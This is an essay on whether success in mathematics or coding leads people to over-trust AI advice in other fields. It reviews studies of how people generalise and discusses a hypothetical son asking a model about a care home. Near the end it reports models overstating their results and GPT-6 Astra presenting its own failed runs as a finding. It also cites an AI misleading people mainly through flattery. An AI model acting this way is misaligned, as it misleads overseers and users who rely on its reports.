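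Levy himself says that people should treat a trespasser's claims as unreliable when they conflict with those of the field's own experts, unless there are clear signs that the field is corrupt. Novices can often follow that rule without estimating r. They only have to notice that they don't know how well the speaker's skill carries over, and that someone else has worked on the question itself. Nguyen's answer to Cholbi also helps, because most listeners aren't complete novices. A nurse, for example, can probably tell a virologist from a heart surgeon even if she can't settle a dispute between virologists.

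Levy's institutions would also have to earn the trust of people who don't already trust them. In trade, people could eventually discover that the flour contained chalk or that a borrower hadn't paid, so a trade association's seal could build up a record. Institutions that vouch for experts would need a similar record, so Goldman's track records become relevant again, as evidence about the institution. A weather service can publish its forecasts next to what happened, but a board that certified moral advisers would have no such record, and people with different moral views would want it to certify different advisers. Nguyen concludes that ethics can have no generally accepted licence of this kind as long as it is an island and people disagree about it as much as they do now.

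## How people generalise from what they see an AI do well

Someone who uses one AI system for many tasks has much the same problem as a listener who knows only that a speaker has won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. They see how well the AI does one task and have to guess how well it will do another. Their guess depends largely on how closely they think its abilities are correlated, which several experiments have measured. The experiments from before 2025 used far weaker systems than today's, so they are little guide to what AI can do now. Their findings about how people generalise should still be more reliable, although people's expectations have probably changed as the systems improved.

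### Expecting an AI to be good at everything

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 Americans answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The AI scores came from variants of two question-answering systems, UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT. The researchers chose variants that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic, so participants had no good reason to rate the AI higher.

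A third of the participants never found out how their partner had done. On average, they thought a human partner got 0.8 more questions right per set than they did, and an AI partner 3.0 more. The other participants saw both real scores after every set. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above human partners who had done equally well.

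Participants also expected an AI's abilities to be more closely correlated across the four topics than a person's. The real correlations were about the same for both, and these participants had been seeing the real scores. They did notice some differences between topics, but what they learned about one seems to have affected their view of the others. People with a weak AI partner began by underestimating it at mathematics and video games, yet after the first round they lowered their estimates for all four topics. Disappointment with its knowledge of art or cities had apparently made them think it was worse at the other two subjects as well.

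*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used tasks that have less in common than trivia about cities and trivia about art. In the study, 240 American adults worked with a simulated assistant on checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten items of each task, with the tasks in random order. After each item, they saw the correct answer and said how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

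People who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI started the next with about 3 points more, or about 4 in a second analysis. Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would have started afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because the assistant was the same throughout, and someone who knew nothing else about it could reasonably expect its abilities to be related.

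Part of this link may come from general trust in machines rather than carry-over, because people who trust machines will expect an AI to do well at both tasks, whatever they see it do. In this study, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust was associated with a starting expectation about 8 points higher. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted what people expected on the next one, at least when the analysis left out their stated beliefs. General trust can't explain that, because the order of the tasks was random.

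### What one answer changes

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found much less generalisation. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The survey did not name any particular model. It collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles, in two standard AI tests, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

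When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. So they trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and drew most of the later questions from those. BERT predicted that a right answer about a television sitcom would have little effect on people's confidence in the AI's arithmetic. It also predicted that people would be more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). One participant's reason was that "the LLM had a problem with an easy question".

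People can be misled even when they generalise only to closely related questions. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never make a mistake in arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and uses it only for arithmetic. A user who tries the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics, give it single-variable problems, and get wrong answers. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, yet its user ends up with more mistakes.

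Vafa and colleagues tested this on eight models: Alpaca, three sizes of Llama-2, StripedHyena Nous, Mistral Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored how well each model's answers matched what people would expect of it. GPT-4 scored highest for users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. But it scored lowest for users who needed to be 99% sure, as someone might with medical advice, because people were too often confident about questions that it got wrong.

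For cautious users, the difference between models was small, with scores ranging only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca on a scale from 0 to 1. BERT also predicted the users' beliefs from the survey, and nobody observed real people deciding when to rely on GPT-4. The study therefore gives good reason to worry about overconfidence in the most capable models, but only slight evidence of how much harm this overconfidence does.

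One of the survey's real examples resembles the problem of moral advice. Some people saw a model correctly answer a question about what Hume thought morality was based on. They then became more confident that it could tell which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong. The largest Llama-2 model got the question about Hume right and the scenarios wrong. People treated knowing what a philosopher wrote as evidence of being able to judge a case, which is a different skill.

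People seem to generalise more accurately about other people than about AI. In a small comparison using chemistry and logic questions, participants who were confident that a person would answer correctly were right more often than those who were confident that a language model would.

### Hard problems and strange mistakes

People may misjudge what an AI can do because they assess it as they would a student. A student who solves a very hard problem can probably solve easy ones, and one who fails an easy problem is unlikely to solve hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect the same of AI. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, and did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy.

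The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's performance expected something quite different, giving it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. The researchers then showed people whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and asked them to predict its chances on another. Success on a hard problem raised people's confidence more than success on an easy one. The researchers estimated the difference at about 13 percentage points between a problem that 87% of people get wrong and one that 7% get wrong.

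If people reason the same way about mathematics beyond school, an AI that proves a theorem mathematicians have failed to prove for decades will gain far more credit than one that gets a thousand sums right. This could make authority transfer more likely, since people may see such a proof as a sign of great general intelligence. But Dreyfuss and Raux measured only how success on one mathematics problem affected expectations about another, so their results don't show whether people would also expect more of the AI in other subjects.

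People only partly correct these expectations with experience. In another experiment, 117 people gave each of 60 problems to either a human or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The name also raised people's initial expectations, but that didn't explain the whole difference. People may therefore generalise more broadly from an AI's successes when it seems more like a person.

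Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment on parenting advice, using a chatbot called Dewey on the website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to answers that the site's staff have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents real exchanges in which Dewey's answer had been useless. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, and others saw stranger ones. In the researchers' example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be useless but understandable, whereas advice on the best brand of baby food would be bizarre.

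Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, but the strange answers reduced participants' confidence in the chatbot, Dewey, by 80% more than the others did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of participants who saw the strange answers chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the other answers. Few people in either group went on to use it (1.3% and 3.3%, respectively).

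These parents saw Dewey answer only questions about parenting, so the experiment can't show whether success in mathematics would have made them trust it more. It does show that people forgive mistakes that sound sensible more easily than absurd ones. A parent who has come to admire an AI for its skill at programming might therefore stop asking it for advice after one absurd reply. Bad advice that sounds sensible is more dangerous, because it does less damage to parents' trust and they may never discover that it was wrong.

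### Why people's inferences look both broad and narrow

In separate studies by Kelly and Biswas and their colleagues, people's opinions of an AI carried over from one task to another, but most of Vafa's participants didn't change their minds. The results probably differ mainly because people saw different amounts of evidence. Vafa's participants saw one answer, Biswas's saw ten for each task, and Kelly's saw the results of up to 16 sets of questions.

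As a rough calculation, suppose someone is 80% confident in an AI at one task, about as firmly as if they had seen it get 8 out of 10 answers right. Another right answer would raise their confidence to 9 out of 11, or 82%, while a wrong one would lower it to 8 out of 11, or 73%. This explains why a failure changes more minds than a success when people already expect the AI to do well. If the person carries 30% of any change over to a different task, as Biswas's participants roughly did, the right answer adds about half a point there, which hardly anyone would report. Ten right answers in a row would raise confidence in the first task to 18 out of 20, or 90%, and add 3 points to the second.

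The studies also measured different things. Vafa and colleagues measured whether an estimate changed, but an estimate can be high for every subject and never change. Kelly's participants expected the AI to beat them before they had seen any of its scores. Someone who already thinks AI is generally brilliant may trust it on arithmetic without inferring anything from a correct answer about a sitcom. So Vafa's result doesn't show that people trust AI only in subjects where it has proved itself.

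How similar the tasks seem also matters. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in mathematics as closely linked to ability in physics, and less so to ability in literature. This fits Vafa's results and would also explain why four kinds of trivia affected one another in Kelly's. If so, success in coding should do little to raise people's opinion of an AI's moral judgement, unless they think both depend mainly on intelligence. Many Americans do seem to think expertise depends mainly on intelligence, judging by what they told Güngör and colleagues they look for in an expert.

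### Questions without a right answer

Trust on moral and personal questions may have another source. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 laboratory study on whether people know what an AI would choose for them. Three hundred Americans first made their own choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing, and cooperating with strangers. They then predicted the average choice GPT-4o would make for a human user in the same situations.

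Participants expected GPT-4o to choose much as people do. Those who could share 100 tokens with a stranger gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, 57% of participants cooperated. Participants predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so only 10%.

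Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more than other participants predicted. People who used AI more often did not make better predictions. When He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict what other humans would choose, they showed a similar tendency to project their own choices, but their average predictions were considerably more accurate.

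A user might therefore follow an AI's advice on what is fair because they assume it shares their sense of fairness, regardless of its record in mathematics. Similarly, the Americans who trusted an engineer on abortion did so once they knew she was on their side. The user, however, may be wrong to assume that the AI agrees with them.

People don't always welcome an AI's judgment on such matters. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people were less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, but also evidence that AI advice can influence moral judgments even when it is inconsistent. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people worked through moral dilemmas with an AI. Some of those whose AI gave arguments credited it with superior logic and a better grasp of ethics. One had considered an option "categorically wrong" until the AI pointed out that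 the situation was ambiguous. Participants in another group did not treat their AI as a moral authority, and some found its decisions ruthless. Those who credited the first AI with moral expertise seem to have done so because of its arguments, since they had no record of its past moral judgments.

The closest evidence to a halo effect from ability comes from *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), which varied how warm and how competent a language model seemed. People rated a moderately competent model as warmer and more empathetic than a minimally competent one. Moderate competence raised perceived warmth nearly two thirds as much as making the model moderately warm did. Raising competence further had no clear additional effect. If people take skill as a sign of kindness, they may be more willing to accept personal advice from a skilled AI, but these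 ratings don't measure whether they would follow it.

### Track record and persuasive skill

An AI can also change people's minds just by arguing well. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated this effect from the trust an AI earns by being right. Their participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. In the first four conversations the AI was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and the researchers then measured how much people relied on it in the fifth.

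When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI 67% of the time if it had been right and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. So people respond strongly to a track record they can see. Without that feedback, they could not tell a good adviser from a bad one through conversation alone. The AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference.

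A good record also made people easier to mislead. In the first experiment, with 123 students, an AI that had been right four times in a row could talk them into a false answer. The AI had no clear advantage when it argued for the truth, unless the participant was already very confident. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

In another version of the experiment, the AI stated an answer without arguing for it. Conversation was substantially more persuasive, but a good track record helped about equally in both versions. Credibility and persuasive skill therefore seem to be at least partly separate.

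In another experiment with feedback, people relied on the AI 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the humans. But the human advisers were other participants rather than experts, and may have argued less well. Jones and colleagues cite two 2026 studies led by Hackenburg that compared AI with experts. In one, AI influenced people's political opinions as effectively as political consultants did, and in the other, it was as effective as expert debaters.

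If people start to follow AI on politics or morals, these results suggest they may do so because it talks well, in which case they would have followed it just as readily if it had never solved an equation. Outside a laboratory, this is hard to distinguish from trust based on AI's technical successes, because people already know something of its reputation before they talk to it. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the AI was high from the start and fell only when people saw it make mistakes. Some of that initial trust might come from what people had heard about its successes in mathematics and coding, but the experiment can't show how much.

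### The experiment that is missing

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which people watch an AI succeed at mathematics or coding and then decide how far to follow it on a moral, personal or political question. Biswas and colleagues came closest, but all three of their tasks had right answers.

A direct test could start with small programming jobs that participants can check by running the program. One randomly chosen group would see the AI's programs work every time, a second would see them fail often, and a third would see no programming. Everyone would then read the same advice on, say, whether to move a frail parent into a care home against her wishes, or whether their country should admit more refugees. Since the wording would be identical, any difference in how far the groups followed the advice would have to come from what they had seen before.

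The researchers would ask for people's opinions before and after the advice, and randomly choose which side the advice supported. Otherwise they might mistake agreement for deference. They should also include another programming question and a factual question about medicine, to see how quickly the added trust fades as the subject gets further from programming.

Other participants would see the same programs and the same advice under the name of a distinguished human programmer. If success in coding increased deference to the programmer as much as to the AI, an ordinary halo effect would be enough to explain it. If it increased deference only to the AI, the likelier explanation would be that people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, as Kelly's participants did. A further group would read the advice under the name of someone who had worked on the question, such as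 a family counsellor. This would test whether success in coding leads people to prefer the AI's advice to a relevant expert's. Most people would find that preference more worrying than a small rise in the AI's ratings.

Half of each group could read a two-sentence recommendation from the AI, and the other half could have a full conversation with it, as in the work of Jones and colleagues. If the conversation changed minds equally in every group, whatever people had seen the AI do, persuasive skill would explain the change. If earned credibility mattered, people who saw the programs work should be persuaded more than people who saw them fail, even by the short recommendation.

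Existing studies offer ways to measure how people generalise from an AI's success. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used a scale that separates trust in an AI's performance, such as its capability and dependability, from moral trust, such as trust in its integrity and goodwill. Success in coding might well raise performance trust without changing moral trust. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) had people choose whether to consult an AI, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in 30 factual, emotional and moral situations, including wanting revenge on someone. Such a choice is stronger evidence than a rating because people have to give up one adviser to get another.

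The experiment would need to be large. Suppose seeing the programs work, rather than fail, shifted people's opinions towards the advice by a fifth of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 390 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. Testing whether the shift was larger for the AI than for the human programmer would take many more. If the two shifts differed by a fifth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in all. If a study of a few hundred people found no difference, there could still be one of this size.

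## Whether the human case is a good model for trust in AI

Without that experiment, the worry that success in mathematics will make people trust AI too much elsewhere rests largely on a comparison with human experts. To assess that comparison, we can imagine an AI model that proves a theorem mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, with proof-checking software confirming every step. A man then asks the model whether his 84-year-old mother, who lives alone, should move into a care home. She has fallen twice this winter, but she wants to stay at home. The model recommends the move in four clear, sympathetic paragraphs. He is inclined to follow the advice, partly because he has read about the theorem.

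### Pauling's readers and the son

The son seems to be in much the same position as the people who read Pauling and bought vitamin C. Nothing can check the advice the way software has checked the proof. If his mother moves and is miserable, he will never learn how she would have done at home. DiPaolo thinks careful listeners come to get bad advice by finding a genuine achievement in a different field, as the son has. The theorem is also better confirmed than the work behind most prizes, so it may mislead him more. If this is right, the warnings about trespassing apply to AI with little change.

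Someone who rejects the comparison would reply that Pauling trespassed because he had spent his life on chemistry and knew too little about clinical trials. The model was trained on text from nearly every field, probably including geriatric medicine, social work and memoirs by people who moved their own parents into care. It is known for mathematics only because its success there made the news. On this view, asking it about ageing is like turning to another entry in an encyclopaedia, and a son who treated it as a mathematician speaking outside his field might ignore good advice.

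The comparison could also hold for the listener but not for the speaker. Whatever text the model learned from, the son has only the theorem and a fluent answer to go on, so his reasons for trust could be as poor as those of Pauling's readers even if the advice is excellent. This view seems the most plausible, except that the model does resemble a human trespasser in some ways.

### What the model knows and what it can judge

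Ballantyne's definition of an expert requires both evidence and skill. A mathematician who gave advice on the care home would probably lack both, but the model's case is more mixed.

The mathematician has probably never read a study of falls among older people, whereas the model was probably trained on many and may be able to look up more. It therefore has more published evidence to draw on than almost any single person. Often the easiest criticism to make of a trespasser is that they haven't read the research, and this criticism mostly fails against the model.

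But whether the mother should move to a care home also depends on evidence about her that isn't in any published research. She may have tripped on a loose rug, or her blood pressure tablets may be making her dizzy. Her closest friends may live on her street. The model has only what the son typed. A doctor on the telephone would have the same problem and would start by asking questions. The model can do that too, but if it recommends a care home based on three sentences, it lacks relevant evidence in Ballantyne's sense.

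Training text is also uneven, and probably contains both Pauling's claims about colds and the trials that refuted them. It may lack some of Levy and Varley's "guardrails", the specialist's sense of which studies and critics to take seriously, because specialists don't write all of it down.

There is more reason to doubt the model's skill. The proof shows that it can construct a long mathematical argument. Ballantyne would want a reason to think that this ability helps it weigh a woman's safety against her wish to stay at home, and the model's wide reading isn't such a reason.

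The way models learn is one reason to doubt that skill in mathematics or coding carries over to family advice. In those technical fields, developers can have software check very many answers and reward the correct ones. For family advice they rely much more on people's ratings, and Mars (2026) notes in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* that raters often reward authoritative vocabulary even when the reasoning is flawed. A model's feedback in mathematics is therefore like a surgeon's, which soon reveals a mistake, while its feedback on family advice is more like a television pundit's, which mainly shows whether the audience liked the answer.

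As with the laureate, how much the theorem should raise the son's trust depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated. Here, though, the relevant correlation is across AI models. Results for people can't establish that correlation, because the schooling and general intelligence that link abilities in people may have no counterpart in AI.

### Transitive expert error

Mars argues that human experts and AI systems go wrong outside their fields for the same reasons. Mars calls this mistake "transitive expert error", which means applying reasoning that works in one field to a problem in another that looks similar but has different causes. Only someone with expertise can make this mistake, because a novice has no well-practised method to misapply.

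The main human example is the 2008 financial crisis. Physicists and mathematicians who had moved into finance priced options with equations like those that describe the flow of heat. The mathematics was similar, but traders, unlike molecules, react to predictions, including those from one another's models. When many firms followed similar models and sold at the same time, they helped cause crashes that were very unlikely according to the models.

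Mars claims that experts at such borders "reliably underperform novices". If true, this would be a stronger objection to trespassing than any of Ballantyne's, but the paper reports no new experiments and the support it cites is thin. It relies repeatedly on a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds about how well experts predict novices' performance, which doesn't test experts in somebody else's field. The financial crisis doesn't test the claim either, since nobody compared the physicists' prices with prices set by novices.

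Some experiments on experts are evidence against the theory. Wineburg's historians did better than students even outside their own period, and Tetlock's political experts did better than undergraduates even outside their specialty. Neither study selected questions on which old habits would be misleading, so Mars could still be right about such questions. The best-supported parts of the theory are the older findings it builds on, that people tend to notice analogies because of surface resemblance and that old habits sometimes interfere with new tasks.

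The extension to AI is an analogy. Many AI models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of the model's specialised parts, known as "experts". Mars imagines a user who asks "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" and means a fishing net. Because "net" and "load" are common words in computing, the router might choose parts suited to computer networks, and the user would get a fluent answer about internet traffic. In another kind of failure, none of the parts suits the question, but the router still has to choose some of them.

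Mars describes these cases as "theoretical illustrations" that still need testing in real systems. A person, too, would need some context to know which kind of net the user meant. The word "expert" makes the parallel look closer than it is, because developers don't usually assign each part of the model a subject. The parts divide the work during training, and the divisions needn't match fields such as computing or fishing. So there is no good reason to think that the part that proved the theorem is now advising the son.

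The model would make a mistake closer to the physicists' if it treated the son's question as a problem of minimising falls, because that part looks most like mathematics, and gave too little weight to what his mother wants. Its answer could be well organised and confident but wrong. Mars gives no evidence that AI models make this mistake, but researchers could look for it.

The paper is more useful as a source of hypotheses to test. Mars suggests that a system should treat it as a sign that it may be near the limit of its competence when the router rates several parts about equally and those parts give conflicting answers. Engineers can measure this inside a model, which nobody could have done with Pauling's brain. Mars also predicts that more capable systems will make more convincing mistakes at the borders between fields unless developers train them to recognise those borders. This prediction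 is plausible but unconfirmed, and if it is right, it is bad news for the son.

### Whether an AI can be an authority

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an expert or an authority. Rico Hauswald argues that "artificial epistemic authorities" are possible. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) associates him with a functional view, on which an authority needs to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. On rival views, an authority must also have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons.

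Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that if language models can't take responsibility or be held accountable, they can't be epistemic authorities. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* In philosophy, "bullshit" usually means speech produced without concern for the truth. Hauswald's question is a good one, since a thermometer has no concern for the truth and is still usually right about the temperature. But people want more than reliability from an adviser, and Mizrahi can say that they also want accountability.

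*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. It draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual qualities of the person who has it. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* criticises Hauswald and other philosophers who revise human concepts to fit AI. It argues that such revisions do little to answer the important questions.

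That criticism seems fair in the son's case. If the model isn't an expert on anything, strictly speaking it can't trespass. But this doesn't give him any better reason to believe the advice. The model comes close to being an expert in mathematics by Ballantyne's definition, and the son still doesn't know whether it is one in elderly care.

### When to defer

Lange is more interested in how people should respond to an AI that does know better than they do. One answer, which philosophers call preemption, is that they should replace their own reasons with its verdict. The main argument for it is that any compromise with a more reliable source makes a person less accurate.

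Suppose a system that reads scans is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, a doctor is right in 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 32% of cases, and the system will be right in about 89% of those. If the doctor followed her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements, she would be right in only 82.5% of all cases, so she would do better to follow the system every time.

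This calculation assumes that the doctor can't tell which disagreements are the exceptions. If she knows about an operation that explains the odd shadow on the patient's scan, and the system lacks that information, she has a good reason to overrule it. Lange worries that people will assume an impressive AI has already taken their reasons into account. The son might assume it has considered his mother's fear of institutions, even though he never mentioned it.

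Lange therefore proposes that users defer by default to an AI that has proved reliable, but withhold or reconsider their deference if the question lies outside the system's "validated domain", there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a source of comparable reliability disagrees, or the user has relevant reasons that the system probably hasn't considered.

On this account the son shouldn't defer. The proof doesn't validate the model on care for the elderly, and he knows a great deal about his mother that he left out of his question. He can still consider the model's arguments, as he would those in a magazine article. A reminder that a doctor could review her tablets before anyone decides would be useful whether or not the model is an authority.

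Lange's rule works best when someone has established what a system is good at. Lange accepts that few current systems qualify, and says narrow medical imaging systems come closest because they can go through rigorous clinical testing in a well-defined domain. A general chatbot answers questions on any subject, and its users have no list of the fields where it has passed such a test.

The rule may also be too demanding if applied strictly. Nobody could validate an adviser on the moral part of the son's question, but people sensibly consult a sister or a priest about such things. Nguyen's example of Jed suggests how trust could develop here too. If the son had found the model's judgment sound on moral questions he could assess for himself, he would have some reason to take it seriously on a harder one. That reason would not depend on the model's ability to prove theorems.

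### Who is responsible for the advice

DiPaolo blames trespassers for abuse and neglect, which assumes that they could have taken more care. That assumption probably doesn't make sense for a language model. If nobody can hold a model accountable, it can't abuse the son's trust any more than a faulty smoke alarm can. But he is just as vulnerable as he would be with a human adviser, so it still matters who could have protected him.

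The company that made the model is the obvious candidate. It chose to offer mathematics and family advice under the same name and in the same chat window, and it probably publicised the theorem. Like a human expert talking to a listener, the company is better able than the son to check how good the model's family advice is, because it already knows far more about this or could find out.

Unlike Pauling, nobody at the company reads the son's question before it is answered. The company's duty therefore has to apply earlier, when it tests the model, trains it to respond to such questions and decides what to advertise. This makes the company more like a drug manufacturer than a doctor, since a manufacturer never meets the patient but still has to find out what the drug does and print the warnings.

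Gerken's guideline would require a disclaimer if users are likely to mistake the AI's advice for expert testimony. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes would help little, because it appears under every answer and so the son can't use it to decide which ones to doubt. The AI would help him more by saying in its answer that the reason for the falls is unknown, and that nobody has tested whether families who follow such advice are glad they did.

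Satta thinks expert witnesses should decline to answer questions outside their field. That rule is probably too strict for a chatbot, because a court can call a better witness, but the son may have nobody else to ask at eleven at night. A model could help him list questions for his mother's doctor without recommending either choice, which would serve him better than refusing to discuss the subject.

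Users have responsibilities too, especially when they pass the advice on. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who outsource intellectual work to AI through enhancements such as brain implants remain fully responsible for mistakes in the research they report. The group that designed the enhancement may sometimes share that responsibility. The same reasoning applies to a social worker who gives the family the model's recommendation as her own, because the family relies on her professional judgment. It applies less well to the son, since he is the novice whom DiPaolo's account is meant to protect.

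### Credentials, voice and reputation

A human expert's credentials give a rough idea of where their competence ends. The son would notice if a professor of mathematics offered to assess his mother. The model has the same name whatever he asks about, so he lacks the cue that makes many human trespassers easy to spot.

Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models, are an imperfect substitute because most users never see them and they can differ even between closely related subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on an index of mathematical ability. It scored 164 on the corresponding index for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

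The limits of AI may also be getting harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly because of simple errors or invented facts. A user who has learned to look for invented facts could find none and conclude the answer is sound.

A second cue is how people talk. Experts outside their field sometimes hesitate or misuse a term, whereas a model writes about dementia as smoothly as it writes about prime numbers. Lange says that AI systems lack such "failure markers" and show no hesitation or self-doubt, which is too strong for chatbots, since they often qualify their answers. But these qualifications help the son only if they appear more often when the advice is wrong. People and models also differ only in degree here, since Pauling was fluent and confident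 about colds.

Some evidence suggests that models sound too sure of their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models' reports overstated their results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes another test, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Researchers caught both mistakes because they knew how to check the work, but the son has no comparable way to catch a mistake about his mother.

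Human experts also have a professional reputation to protect. Hayek thought that fellow scientists would restrain a laureate who went too far, and a geriatrician who gave reckless advice could lose the respect of colleagues, or even a licence. A model has no such colleagues. Its maker has a commercial reputation, but this covers every subject at once and suffers mainly from mistakes that people notice, and bad advice about a care home may go unnoticed.

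Mars thinks experts feel pressure to find an explanation because admitting that they can't conflicts with their professional identity. A model has no reputation to lose by admitting ignorance, so developers could in principle train it to do so more readily than a famous chemist would. But commercial pressure could discourage them, because they may lose customers to a rival whose model always gives an answer.

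### Testing and scale

The biggest advantage of AI over a human expert is that researchers can test it on a huge number of questions. Nobody could have asked Pauling to predict the results of a thousand unpublished trials, but researchers could give a model the records of several thousand older people and ask it to predict who would fall again, who would go into hospital and who would say a year later that they were content. Comparing its predictions with those of geriatricians would provide the track record that Ballantyne wants from people who say their skills carry over to another field.

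Such a test would cover only the factual part of the son's question. The moral part has no answer key, but repeated questioning can still reveal some faults. Researchers could put the same case to the model a thousand times and change only a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the mother's name. If the advice changed systematically, something would be wrong with it. This would work less well on a person, who would notice the repetition and try to be consistent. But a model whose advice stayed consistent could still be too quick to recommend a care home.

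Testing has shown that AI models with similarly high general scores can differ widely in practical work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

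In the earlier round described by Hong and colleagues, the models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that needed judgment. This resembles the difference between proving a theorem and advising the son. But the tasks were things like planning research and designing charts, so the results don't show how good the advice would be. The sample was also small. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count 11 tasks in that round, all from one organisation. Still, an index built from many benchmarks can fail to show a 17-point gap in office work, so a single theorem is a poor basis for judging advice about a parent.

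Test results also go out of date quickly. Epoch tested Fable 5.1 in October and Fable 5.2 in November. Patients can judge a geriatrician's next decision partly by her record over ten years, but the son may be using a version that nobody outside the company has examined. The company can repeat its tests on each new version, which is another reason to put much of the duty on it.

The other major difference is how many people a single system can mislead. Pauling also reached a huge audience, but through a book that any doctor could read and criticise. A model gives each family its own answer in private, so outsiders can't easily see whether the answers lean one way. If a million families consulted it in a year and a slight bias led 2% of them to wrongly choose a care home, 20,000 parents would be affected.

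Doctors also make such mistakes, but they don't all make the same ones, so a second opinion may catch an error. Asking the same model again, or asking a friend who consulted it, is much less likely to catch one. However, a company that discovers the bias can correct it for everyone who asks from then on, which nobody could do for Pauling's readers.
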